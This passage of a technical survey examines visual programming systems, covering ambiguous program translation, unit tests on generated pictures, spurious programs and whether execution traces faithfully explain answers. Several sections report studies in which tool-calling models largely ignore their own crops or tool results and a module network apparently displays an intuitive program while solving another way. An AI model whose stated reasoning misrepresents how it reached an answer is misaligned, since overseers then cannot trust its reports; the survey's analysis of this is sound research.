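Before tuning, the meaning of "plastic" in a VisProg program comes entirely from pretraining. EVPG changes that meaning using the same kind of evidence that allowed many interpretations in the digit sums.

Another question in the paper is whether a picture shows a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. Suppose the chair is plastic and the laptop is metal, but the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to the laptop being plastic and 0.1 to the chair being plastic. Under the same "or" rule that allowed a car to confuse pedestrians with red lights, the probability of the correct final answer is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.37$. Raising the laptop's probability by 0.01 adds 0.009 to this, while raising the chair's by 0.01 adds only 0.007. Training therefore pushes up the probability of the false statement, that the laptop is plastic, more strongly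 than that of the true one.

Several things limit the damage. The networks start from a roughly correct grounding, and Wan and colleagues adjust only a few of BLIP's layers, in small steps. Many GQA programs also contain just one call to a vision model, so the final answer often serves as a label for that call's output. Training on a question about what the chair is made of would correct the mistake above. NLVR2 offers less protection because its answers are only true or false, and checking one of its statements usually means combining several outputs.

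It is hard to tell whether the groundings drifted, because the paper doesn't score individual calls before and after training. When the researchers altered the inputs or modules in a fifth of the training programs, so that these made the wrong calls, the tuned system's accuracy on GQA fell by only 0.1 points. They present this as robustness to bad programs. It also means that one can hardly tell from final accuracy whether a fifth of the training programs made the wrong calls.

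The transfer from GQA to Open Images is better evidence for EVPG. Tuning InternVL1.5 directly on GQA's questions and answers raised its own accuracy on Open Images by 1.7 points. VisProg's programs gained 2.9 points when they called that tuned model, and 4.1 points with tuning through the programs instead. If training had mainly taught the networks replies that cancel out within GQA's programs, those replies should have been less useful in programs for another dataset. A plausible explanation for the transfer, which the paper also gives, is that both datasets lead to simple questions about crops, such as what a person is wearing.

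Replacing a logical DSL with Python does not protect against reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues expect them however a system reasons. They also describe *joint reasoning shortcuts*, which can arise when a system learns both its rules and its concepts, so that an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. These can vastly outnumber the shortcuts possible under fixed rules. EVPG avoids them by leaving the language model unchanged. Wan and colleagues note that other researchers train the language model to write better programs. If a designer trained both the language model and the detectors only on final answers, a wrong program and a wrong detector could both be rewarded when their errors combined to give a correct answer.

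## Where the program comes from: a sentence or a few examples

Even with perfect detectors and a correct executor, a system gives wrong answers if its program expresses something the user didn't mean. The program writer usually translates a sentence into a program. In other systems, it starts from a few pictures that fit a concept and a few that don't, and has to find a program that separates them. In both cases, more than one program can fit the input, and the executor will run any of them.

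### One sentence, several programs

"Every cup is next to a plate" has two readings. In Python, with `near` as a test for closeness, they are

```
all(any(near(c, p) for p in plates) for c in cups)
any(all(near(c, p) for c in cups) for p in plates)
```

The first program checks that each cup has some plate next to it. The second looks for a single plate next to all the cups. Suppose a photograph shows a long table with one cup beside one plate at each end. The first program returns true and the second returns false, although both call the same detectors on the same objects. Most people would mean the first. But with "Every chair is facing a stage" they would probably mean the second, so a program writer can't rely on always putting `all` on the outside.

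If "left of" replaces "next to", the two programs agree on every picture that contains a cup, because a plate to the right of the rightmost cup is also to the right of every other cup. Testing a program writer only on left and right therefore won't show which reading it uses.

The word "the" usually carries an assumption, or presupposition, that exactly one such thing is in view. When NS-CL's executor runs on true and false values, it stops if that assumption is false, whereas ViperGPT's examples take the first object found. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen, 2024) reprints one such example, for "Do the letters have blue color?", with a comment that the question assumes there is only one letter. If a sign has one blue letter and nine red ones, the answer depends on which letter the detector lists first. If the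 detector finds no letters, the program crashes because an empty list has no first member.

When a sentence contains a vague word such as "near", the program writer has to invent a number. ViperGPT's `distance` function returns the gap between two boxes in pixels, so the program has to compare that gap with some limit. Fifty pixels might be the width of a finger in a close-up and the width of a street in a view from a hill. A program can avoid the limit by returning the nearest object, but it will then return an object even when none is near.

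### How the prompt steers the translation

The examples in a prompt can also change what a phrase refers to. In RefCOCO, a benchmark where a system has to find the object described, some descriptions of clothing refer to the person wearing it. Stanic and colleagues found this convention written into ViperGPT's examples for RefCOCO. They ran ViperGPT's public code with GPT-3.5, because Codex was no longer available. The returned boxes overlapped the correct ones by 60.5% on average with 16 examples that programmers had written for the benchmark, and by 46.7% without them.

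Their own system replaces such examples in two ways. First, they added more specific functions, such as `get_patch_left_of`, `sort_patches_left_to_right` and, for videos, `get_video_segment_before_event`, because language models had been confusing left with right and earlier with later. For "the second person from the right", a model correctly sorted the people from left to right but took the second in the list instead of the second from last. A clearly named function lets the designer decide once which direction counts as left. Some of these mistakes can still happen, because the model has to pick the right position in the sorted list.

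Second, the researchers had the language model write its own example programs. They gave it 16 questions with pictures and correct answers, and it wrote programs for them without seeing any examples. The researchers kept the programs that performed best and put them in the prompt for later questions. They also let the system retry after a crash and lower the detector's threshold if the detector found nothing.

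The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, with Google's code-bison writing the programs. The first two columns give average overlap and the last two give accuracy, both in percent.

| Set-up | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | GQA | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT's functions, no examples | 38.4 | 32.0 | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| More specific functions | 42.3 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
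| Automatically written examples | 47.3 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| New attempts after a crash | 48.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| Adjustable detector threshold | 51.2 | 45.7 | 33.4 | – |

Much of the 46-point gain on NExT-QA may come from programs that now run, and only a little from a better understanding of "before" and "after". The questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%, and the starting score of 11.5% means that many programs didn't return a usable answer. A language model that received the question and options but not the video scored 53.3%. On GQA, the best version still did worse than PaLI-3, the question-answering model that its programs call, which scored 40.1% when given the questions directly.

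The automatic examples are selected only by whether their answers are correct, so a program that was right by luck can enter the prompt, and the language model may then imitate its mistake. This is less likely on RefCOCO, where the answer is a box in the picture, than on yes-or-no questions in GQA.

An adjustable threshold also makes a predicate's result depend on the rest of the program. Whether a doubtful object counts as a mug can depend on whether the program failed on the first attempt. Adjusting the threshold raised the scores, presumably because a question about "the mug" is good evidence that the picture contains one.

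### Right answers from wrong programs

Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, measured how often a program gives the right answer without expressing the question. They took 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly, all written by CodeLlama-7B, a small open language model for code. According to the abstract, 33% of such programs were incorrect. (The introduction states that only 33% were correct, but the other percentages in that sentence fit only if 33% were incorrect.)

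The paper's section on human evaluation gives a lower figure, 23%. Two experienced programmers graded each program from 0 (correct) to 3 (irrelevant), and an average grade of 1 or less counts as "fully correct" in the published table. But a grade of 1 meant that the program answers the question with some issues, so the 23% leaves out minor faults. The programmers also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.24 on the four grades and 0.59 when the grades were reduced to two. The exact proportion of wrong programs is therefore uncertain, but it is too large to ignore on any of these counts.

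A correct answer is weak evidence that a program is correct, because many answers are easy to get by luck. Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a plastic table, and a program returns yes if it finds anything plastic or any table. It will be right about pictures that contain a plastic table and pictures with neither plastic nor tables. It fails only on pictures that contain something plastic or a table but no plastic table, such as one with just a wooden table, and a test set may contain few of those for any one question.

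### Testing programs on generated pictures

Programmers look for this kind of mistake with unit tests, which run code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. An earlier method, *PropTest* (2024), had a language model write code that checks properties of a program's answer, such as whether the answer to a question about colour is a colour. A program that returns the colour of the wrong object would still pass this check.

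ViUniT, the method of Panagopoulou and colleagues, tests the program on new pictures instead:

1. A language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the answer that would be correct for it.
2. The system selects five descriptions. It first takes one for each possible answer, then adds descriptions that differ as much as possible from those it already has.
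3. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures.
4. Each candidate program runs on all the pictures. It gets 1 point for an expected answer, 0 for any other answer and −0.1 for a crash. The program with the highest average answers the original question.

With many tests and several candidate programs, the tests worked better when the language model had not seen the programs. Most of the benefit came from the first five tests.

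The supplement to *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou et al., 2025) gives the example question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?". Three of the five test pictures were supposed to show a plastic table.

| Program | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Looks for "plastic table" and returns yes if there is one | 3 of 5 |
| Looks for "plastic" and for "table" and returns yes if either is there | 3 of 5 |
| Looks for tables, then checks for the property "plastic" | 5 of 5 |

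The second program is logically wrong, and the tests exposed the error. The first is a good translation, but it failed because it answered yes on every test picture, so the detector must have labeled other things as plastic tables. ViUniT measures how well a program works with a particular set of detectors, so a low score can come from the program or the detectors.

The winning program also has a fault. It loops over the tables, but each time it checks the whole picture for a plastic table instead of checking the current table. The loop therefore only ensures that the picture contains a table, and the rest of the answer depends on the network that evaluates the picture. Five tests were not enough to reveal this.

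A second example asks whether the white vehicle is to the left of the yellow one. Two of the candidate programs differ only in how they choose the vehicle that "the" refers to. One takes the first vehicle of each colour that the detector lists, and it passed three of the five tests. The other, which won, takes the leftmost of each colour and passed four. In the test it failed, it returned "no" when the expected answer was "No Answer", presumably because one of the vehicles the question presupposes was missing from the picture.

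### What the tests improved

When ViUniT chose among five programs, 86% of the chosen programs that answered correctly were "fully correct" by the lenient standard above, up from 77%. The proportion graded incorrect or irrelevant fell from 14% to 5%. The most common fault changed from wrong logic to a missing check. For example, a program might take the first item of a list without checking that the list has one. This is the same presupposition problem, and ViUniT often misses it because most test pictures contain the objects the question mentions.

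The paper reports that ViUniT improves accuracy by an average of 11.4 points over a single program, across two program writers and three benchmarks. In two of the benchmarks, Winoground and SugarCREPE, the system decides whether a sentence fits a picture. Half the pairs fit, so always answering yes would score 50%. ViUniT scored between 47% and 52%, while the single programs scored between 31% and 43%. The gains on these two benchmarks show mainly that the single programs often crashed.

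GQA is more informative. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of programs written by CodeLlama and by CodeGemma, another small model. In the last column, BLIP-2 answers the question directly whenever the program crashes, as is common in other papers.

| Method on GQA | Crash counts as wrong | BLIP-2 answers after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 36.0 / 41.8 | 44.8 / 44.8 |
| Most common answer of five programs | 42.5 / 43.9 | 49.1 / 46.6 |
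| Best of five programs by unit tests | 49.3 / 48.0 | 49.3 / 48.1 |

When BLIP-2 answers in place of programs that crash, unit tests add 3 to 5 points to a single program's score. Compared with a simple vote among five programs, they add 0.2 points for CodeLlama and 1.5 for CodeGemma. Across all three benchmarks, the BLIP-2 fallback reduces the average improvement over a single program from 11.4 points to 1.8. Much of ViUniT's accuracy gain therefore comes from selecting programs that run. Its effect on program quality is probably more valuable, though the evidence for that effect comes from two people's grades.

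The highest GQA scores came from using the tests to decide when to discard a program. If a single program's average test score was below 0.7, the system sent the question to BLIP-2 instead. Accuracy rose to 54.2% with CodeLlama and 54.6% with CodeGemma. The improvement came from running fewer programs, so many answers no longer have a readable derivation.

The tests are often wrong. Three people checked 300 of them and found that the generated picture matched the expected answer in 75% of cases overall and 68% on GQA. The most common error was that the image generator had left out an object. If each GQA test independently has a 68% chance of being right, a set of five will have at least four right tests 49% of the time. A program that made no mistakes would fail every faulty test, so it would miss the threshold of 0.7 about half the time. In practice, faulty tests probably cluster on the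 questions that are hard to draw.

The ambiguity of the sentences also limits the tests, because the expected answers depend on a language model's interpretation. If its interpretation of "Every cup is next to a plate" matches the program writer's, the tests will confirm that reading even if the user meant something else. Unless one of the five pictures shows separate place settings, both programs will pass.

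### Training the program writer, and later work

A designer can also use right answers to train the program writer. Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* that there is no dataset of human judgments on visual programs to train on. Their method rewards programs that answer training questions correctly, including those that are right by luck. They used human corrections to keep training stable. Panagopoulou and colleagues replaced this reward with a program's score on the unit tests, which requires no correct answers. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher on average, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. With CodeGemma, the share of programs that crashed fell from 11.7% to 4.7%.

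Later papers disagree about how much of the remaining error comes from the program. *CobraVPS* (Chen et al., 2025) found that logically correct code does not always give the right answer, as with the plastic tables. It chose code templates for accuracy instead of logic alone and improved on the best earlier method by up to 5.4%.

Marsili and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, estimated the program's share of the errors more directly, for questions about three-dimensional space. Their system, VADAR, would answer 83.0% correctly if its object detector, attribute predictor and depth estimator were replaced with perfect substitutes. Because this is 24% above the best end-to-end model, they conclude that vision is the bottleneck. But by the guarantee for fixed executors, the errors on the other 17% must come from wrong programs or from faults in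 the questions and their answer key. So programs remain a substantial source of error on difficult questions.

### A program from six pictures

ViUniT chooses a program by how well it fits a few labelled pictures. Some learners get only the pictures, without a sentence. Andreas, Klein and Levine's classifier also worked from examples, but it scored each candidate description with a neural interpreter. With a fixed executor, one can list exactly which programs fit the examples.

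Suppose every picture shows two objects side by side, each red or blue and each a cube or a sphere. A person labels six pictures.

| Left object | Right object | Fits the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue sphere | yes |
| red cube | blue cube | yes |
| red cube | red sphere | yes |
| blue sphere | blue cube | no |
| blue cube | blue sphere | no |
| blue sphere | blue sphere | no |

The learner searches programs of five forms: "there is a D", "there is no D", "there is exactly one D", "every object is D" and "the left object is D". D can be a colour, a shape or a colour with a shape, which gives eight descriptions and 40 programs. Five of the 40 are true of the first three pictures and false of the last three. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible pictures each program accepts.

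| Program | Predicates used | Pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| There is a red object | 1 | 12 |
| The left object is red | 1 | 8 |
| There is a red cube | 2 | 7 |
| There is exactly one red cube | 2 | 6 |
| The left object is a red cube | 2 | 4 |

The five programs agree on only one of the ten pictures the learner hasn't seen, the one with two blue cubes. If the person meant "there is a red cube", the learner needs three more pictures to establish this: a red sphere beside a blue one, a red cube to the right of a blue sphere, and two red cubes.

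Without those pictures, the learner needs another way to choose, and a common one is to prefer short programs. Here, that leaves "there is a red object" and "the left object is red", and rules out "there is a red cube". The preference assumes that the concepts people have in mind tend to have short programs in this DSL. But length depends on which primitives the designer supplied. With an open-vocabulary detector, `exists("red cube")` is a single call, just like `exists("red")`, so the preference no longer separates them.

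One could instead assume that the person picked the positive pictures at random from those that fit the concept. If any red object would do, it would then be a strange coincidence for all three pictures to have a red cube on the left. These three pictures are 27 times as likely under "the left object is a red cube" as under "there is a red object", because the first concept covers 4 pictures and the second covers 12. This assumption favours the most specific program, while the preference for short programs favours less specific ones. Both are reasonable, but neither selects "there is a red cube" in this example.

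Detector errors make the search even harder. If the network for Red misses the cube in the second picture, that picture appears to contain two blue cubes, and none of the 40 programs fits all six labels. A learner that requires a perfect fit would then reject every program, including the correct one. Allowing some mismatches can keep the correct program, but it also keeps more of the wrong ones.

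### Spurious programs in NS-CL

Mao and colleagues faced an early version of this problem when they trained NS-CL's parser from answers alone. A *spurious program* gives the right answer to a training question without expressing it. For "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", the correct program and a spurious one are

```
Count(Filter(Cube, Relate(Behind, Filter(Sphere, Scene))))
Count(Filter(Cube, Scene))
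```

If all the cubes in a scene happen to be behind the sphere, both programs return the right number, and training rewards both equally.

The large number of questions helps the parser learn the correct program. The parser encodes concept words only by type, so if it leaves out the relation here, it will also leave it out in other questions of the same form. The spurious program fails whenever a cube stands in front of the sphere. Over many scenes it earns a lower average reward than the correct program, so training gradually favours the correct one. A learner with six pictures cannot rely on an average over many scenes.

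This works only if the detectors are already fairly good. While the network for Behind is still near chance, the correct program may give the right answer less often than the one that ignores the relation, and training then reinforces the wrong program. The curriculum reduces this danger by starting with questions about single objects, which have fewer possible programs and no relations to ignore. Mao and colleagues also search for programs beyond those the parser samples, to make the reward signal less noisy. After training, the parser's programs almost always gave the right answer when run on true scene descriptions, so few spurious programs can have survived.

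### When the rule and the concepts are both wrong

Marconato and colleagues describe joint reasoning shortcuts, in which a wrong rule and wrong concepts cancel out. These can arise even in simple arithmetic. Suppose a system sees two handwritten digits and learns to tell whether their sum is odd or even, given only the correct answers and not the rule or the digit labels. The network might learn to read every odd digit as 2 and every even digit as 0, while the system learns the rule "odd if the readings add up to 2".

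| Digits | Readings | Sum of readings | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 2 and 0 | 2 | odd |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 4 | even |
| 4 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 | even |

The system answers correctly for every pair of digits. But if a designer replaces the learned rule with the correct one and keeps the network, the system labels every sum even, because the network's readings are always even. If the designer replaces the network with a perfect digit reader and keeps the learned rule, the system labels 3 + 4 even and 1 + 1 odd.

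XOR shows how many more solutions fit the answers when the system learns the rule too. With the rule fixed, 16 readings of the four pairs of binary digits fit. If the system can also learn any of the 16 possible rules for two binary digits, 168 combinations of a reading and a rule fit. In 24 of these, the network distinguishes all four pairs, so a person could repair the system by renaming its outputs and rewriting the rule to match. In the other 144, the network outputs the same values for at least two different pairs, and renaming can't separate them.

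NS-CL learns its parser and its concepts from the same answers, so it could in principle have this problem too. Suppose the parser always swaps the two objects in a relation, so that "Is there a cube left of the sphere?" becomes a program that looks for a sphere left of the cube. Suppose also that the network for Left fires when an object is on the right. In a scene with one cube and one sphere, the two errors cancel and the answer is correct.

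Counting questions can expose the pair of errors. If two cubes stand to the left of one sphere, the swapped program for "How many cubes are left of the sphere?" counts spheres, so it can't return the correct answer, two. Mao and colleagues also freeze the perception networks while the parser learns its longest programs, so the detectors can't adapt to a parser mistake during that stage. To go uncorrected, a wrong program must produce the correct answer with the concepts as they are.

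## What an execution trace explains

Running a visual program leaves an *execution trace*, a record of every step with its inputs and outputs. Someone who doubts an answer can look in the trace for the reason behind it, which Surís and colleagues present as a major advantage over end-to-end models. People who call such a trace "faithful" may mean either that the recorded steps produced the answer or that the outputs of those steps are true of the picture.

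Suppose a program has to decide whether there is a mug on a desk. It calls a detector for "mug", gets one box, checks that the box is on the desk and returns yes. The box actually contains a pencil holder, and the real mug is half hidden behind a monitor. The answer is right and the trace records exactly how the system reached it, but the trace's most important line, which identifies the object in the box as a mug, is false. Conversely, a multimodal model might write "there is a white mug behind the monitor", which is true, although it chose "yes" only because questions about mugs on desks usually have that answer.

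A trace is *causally faithful* if its steps produced the answer, and *true* if its outputs match the image. Surís and colleagues claim that ViperGPT's traces are faithful by construction, by which they mean causally faithful. The module-wise scores of Subramanian and colleagues measure whether traces are true.

### From a readable program to an explained answer

A common argument for visual programs is that the program is readable and produced the answer, so the answer is explained. Written out with everything it needs, the argument is longer:

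1. A person who reads the program understands what each step is supposed to compute.
2. Running the program on this picture produced the answer.
3. Every primitive returned a value that is true of the picture.
4. The program expresses the question.
5. Therefore, the trace shows why the answer is correct.

The short version leaves out the premises that the detectors' outputs are true and that the program matches the question. Without them, we can conclude only that the trace shows how the system got from those outputs to its answer. That is enough for an engineer who wants to fix the system, but not for a user who wants to know whether to believe the answer.

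| System | Premise most at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA, or NS-CL run on true and false | the outputs are true | a half-hidden cube has no box |
| NS-CL run on scores | a reader understands each step | nothing in "red cube" reveals that the executor takes a minimum |
| Network of trained modules | the outputs are true | a counting module makes up for bad outputs from find |
| VisProg or ViperGPT | the outputs are true, or the program expresses the question | the program uses the first of several men |
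| Program with a single general question-answering call | a reader understands each step | the only step is the whole question |
| System that switches models after a crash | the program produced the answer | BLIP-2 answers instead |
| Model that calls image tools while reasoning in text | the program produced the answer | the model ignores its own crop |

Even when every premise holds, the trace does not explain the detectors' outputs. For example, it records that the network for Red fired on an object, but not what in the pixels made it fire.

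### How often a right answer rests on a wrong trace

Suppose a program makes five calls, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right in $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of runs. Suppose also that a trace with at least one wrong output still leads to the right yes-or-no answer half the time. The system then answers correctly in about 80% of runs, and the share of those right answers that rest on a wrong trace is

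$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.41}{0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.41} \approx 26\%.$$

The share depends on the program's length and on how likely a wrong trace is to reach the right answer by luck. The last column assumes a question with many possible answers, where this happens only 10% of the time.

| Calls | Runs with a fully correct trace | Right yes-or-no answers with a wrong trace | Right open answers with a wrong trace |
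|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 59% | 26% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 16% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all occurred on the same dark or blurry pictures, 90% of the five-call traces would be fully correct, and only about 5% of the right yes-or-no answers would come from a wrong trace. Later steps also often remove earlier mistakes, so a wrong trace may lead to the right answer more than half the time. If it did so 80% of the time, the system's accuracy would rise to 92%, but 36% of its right answers would then come from a wrong trace. Accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how many traces are correct.

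### Finding the step that went wrong

The simplest way to find an error is to compare each output with the picture. In one trace from Wan and colleagues, the question-answering model gets the first two steps right and then wrongly reports popsicles in both photographs, so anyone looking at the photographs can see which two calls failed. Checking outputs by eye is too slow for thousands of runs, so researchers also replace parts of the system and observe how the answers change.

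One way to find the source of a wrong answer is to replace the detectors' outputs with the true facts about the picture. If the answer becomes right, the detectors caused the error. Amizadeh and colleagues used this test to attribute nearly all of their system's errors on photographs to vision. Another way is to replace the program with one known to be correct. Bahdanau and colleagues did this with networks of trained modules, which still often failed on unfamiliar combinations, so the program generator was not the only source of error.

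These tests can mislead when two errors cancel. Suppose a picture shows three cubes and two spheres, but the detectors find only two cubes and one sphere. Asked whether there are more cubes than spheres, the program correctly answers yes. If an engineer replaces only the list of spheres with the true one, the program compares two with two and wrongly answers no, because the error in the cube count remains. Replacing both lists restores the right answer.

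A third kind of test changes one intermediate value and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Because the executor is fixed, one can calculate the expected answer in advance. In ViperGPT's muffin program, changing the number of children from two to four must change the answer from 4 to 2. If it didn't, something outside the trace would be producing the answer. Passing this test shows that the trace is causally faithful but doesn't show that its contents are true. Deleting the box around the pencil holder changes the mug program's answer from yes to no, although the box never contained a mug.

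Surís and colleagues considered it impractical to grade ViperGPT's intermediate outputs because nobody had labelled them. Instead, they replaced each module with a default meant to provide no information, such as a `find` that always returns the whole picture, and measured how much performance fell on the questions that used the module. On RefCOCO, vision modules and Python functions were about equally important.

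A large drop in such a test means that the answers depend on the module, but not that its outputs are usually correct. A small drop is also hard to interpret, because the whole picture still contains the object and a later call to a question-answering model could find the answer there without `find`. That problem did not arise on RefCOCO, where programs had no such call, but it would on GQA.

### VisProg's visual rationales

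Every VisProg module has a function that draws its inputs and outputs, and the interpreter joins the drawings into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. They read about 100 rationales for each of four tasks to find out where errors came from. On GQA, the leading cause was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the samples. On NLVR2, they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise accuracy by up to 24%. Most errors in naming people and objects came from the facts that GPT-3 listed, and most errors in editing pictures came from selecting the wrong region.

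The 24% is an upper limit, because correcting one step may reveal a mistake in the next. The figures also describe the models of 2022, and Wan and colleagues later found very few wrong programs when they inspected VisProg. Reading traces can also expose faults in the test data. *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering with Procedural Programs* (2023) sorts errors into wrong programs, failed modules and wrong labels, and finds that on short, low-quality videos most errors come from the modules or the labels.

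Gupta and Kembhavi also used the rationales to revise instructions that had failed. When a rationale showed that the detector had received a vague word such as "item", they changed the word to "kitchen appliance". When GPT-3 listed the wrong person for "CEO of IBM", they asked for the most recent CEO. With the revised instructions, F1 for naming people and objects rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and the success rate for picture editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%, about seven more successes out of 107 instructions.

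Nobody in this experiment revised the instructions without seeing the rationales, so some of the gain may come simply from a second attempt. But the rationales probably helped with at least some of the revisions. If a system puts the wrong name on a face, the rationale shows whether GPT-3 listed a former chief executive or the image model confused two people. These mistakes need different corrections, and the final picture doesn't show which one occurred.

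### What people learn from intermediate outputs

Engineers who built a system know what to look for in its traces. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tested whether other people can use them too. Their network answers CLEVR questions with trained modules. At each step it runs every module and averages the results with weights it computes from the question. One version learned these weights from answers alone, and another also learned from correct programs. They compared the network with MAC, which has no named modules.

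People saw the words and image regions that each system attended to at each step. In one task, they also saw the answer and rated how clearly they understood the process, from 1 to 4. In the other, they predicted, without seeing the answer, whether it would be right. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | Clarity rating | Correct predictions | Accuracy on CLEVR |
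|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with correct programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, trained from answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People were worst at predicting the failures of the system they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to display an intuitive program while solving the question in some other way. This is plausible, but the differences are too small to confirm it. Judging by the margins of error, there were only about 200 predictions per system, and the ranges for all three overlap. People's predictions were clearly better than chance only for the version trained from answers alone. The study is therefore good evidence that modules make a process *seem* clearer, but weak evidence that they help people notice errors.

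Predicting failures is also harder in ordinary use, where most answers are right. Suppose the system is right 93% of the time, and a person correctly judges 62.5% of both its right and wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the person would flag about 44 of the 70 wrong ones and about 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong.

The steps people saw also only approximated the network's computation, because the display showed just the module with the highest weight at each step. The approximation was close, since making the network use that module alone lowered its accuracy only from 93.0% to 90.0%, or from 96.5% to 94.8% for the version trained with programs.

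More recent studies mostly concern explanations in ordinary sentences. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) recruited 160 people to judge systems that answer questions about pictures. The participants saw the pictures in colour and didn't know that some of the answers came from systems given greyscale versions. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of each answer.

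In the study, people who saw explanations rated the systems higher on every ability, including recognising colours, even though the systems couldn't see colour and all the greyscale answers were wrong. For one model on real photographs, the average colour rating was 2.36 out of 5 with explanations and 1.73 without. The explanations should have helped people notice this limitation, but they often mentioned plausible colours, such as green for trees, that the systems must have guessed.

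Unlike execution traces, these explanations were text the models wrote, and nothing ensured that they described how the answers came about. An NS-VQA trace for a greyscale picture would list a colour for every object, and a person could compare each colour with the original. But people may not make that comparison if they already accept the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on written chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed, and missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. If the same holds for visual programs, people are unlikely to notice a wrong trace behind a right answer. They may also overlook a missing check, as when VisProg queries a curtain's colour without confirming that the crop contains a curtain.

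*From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared two displays of the same coding-agent records, and its results suggest that people located errors more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with the ordinary log. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has separate measures of whether people understand the structure of a trace, find its errors and trust it to the right degree. The results of Hu and colleagues are a good reason to measure these separately.

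### When something else produced the answer

Traces can also be causally unfaithful. When a program crashes, many systems return an answer from an end-to-end model. The program is still readable, but it had no part in producing that answer.

The GQA scores that Panagopoulou and colleagues report for single programs include answers from BLIP-2, which answered when a program crashed. BLIP-2 supplied about one in five of the correct answers counted for CodeLlama's programs and about one in fifteen of those counted for CodeGemma's.

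The fallback in ViperGPT's backpack example is different because the program itself calls BLIP-2. The program therefore did produce the answer, and the trace records which branch it took. But when the fallback runs, the trace explains no more than BLIP-2's reply does, so a user needs to see which branch ran as well as the code. Surís and colleagues mention that they removed comments and error handling from the examples in their paper, which makes the programs easier to read but hides some of what can happen when a step fails.

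The connection between the trace and the answer is looser in multimodal models that call image tools while they reason in text. ViperGPT's answer is the value its program returns, but a tool-calling model writes the answer itself, so it can write "seven" even when its code returned a count of eight.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two models of this kind, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by changing an intermediate value. They replaced each crop with a region that hardly overlapped it. In a separate test, they left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy on the small-object benchmark V*.

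| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 points | −13.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 points | −8.2 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner's method with rewards for useful crops | −3.7 points | −17.8 points |

For the first two models, the effect of wrong crops was too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their crops. The test supports this, but it may understate the crops' influence because the written reasoning stayed the same when the crops changed. If a model had already described a crop in words, that description could still guide the answer. The model also still had the whole photograph.

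Training rewarded the researchers' own model, in the last row, when its crops alone were enough to answer the question, and rewarded it more when the crops were also small. Its answers depended on the crops more than the other two models' answers did, but still much less than they depended on the text.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, asked whether tools let a model solve problems it couldn't otherwise solve. In one example, a model asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph writes code that only reloads and displays the photograph, then answers. The study compared two models that write code, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with the same models without tools and with a separate model trained only on text reasoning. At least one of the settings without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme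 solved.

This overlap alone doesn't prove that the models ignored their tools, because a model that can answer a question without a tool may still rely on the tool when it has one. Guo and colleagues therefore also edited the models' records. In one version they kept the tool call and blanked its result, and in the other they kept the result and removed the call. On real-world photographs, DeepEyesV2's correctness stayed the same on 90.0% of questions with the result blanked, but on only 82.8% with the call removed. Writing the call apparently affected its answers more than reading the result did. For Thyme, both figures were above 99%.

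A tool call in the record is not evidence that the tool's result affected the answer. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it corrected an answer in 9.3% of cases and introduced an error in 9.4%, compared with the same model without tools. *FaithEyes* (2026) notes that a bonus for calling tools increases the number of calls without making their outputs more helpful. These results come from a few open models on particular benchmarks, and the *VisualNeedle* results suggest that crops matter more on harder questions.

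### Whether the opacity has only moved

Even an accurate and causally faithful trace ends in calls to networks that nobody can interpret. One could therefore argue that visual programs only replace one large opaque network with several smaller ones, and that a readable program makes people forget that these networks are opaque.

Smaller tasks are easier to test. It is usually clear whether an object in a picture is a hat, so a designer can label some objects and count the detector's mistakes without understanding how the network works. If the detector makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen objects, its error rate on objects of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result applies to every program that gives the detector similar objects.

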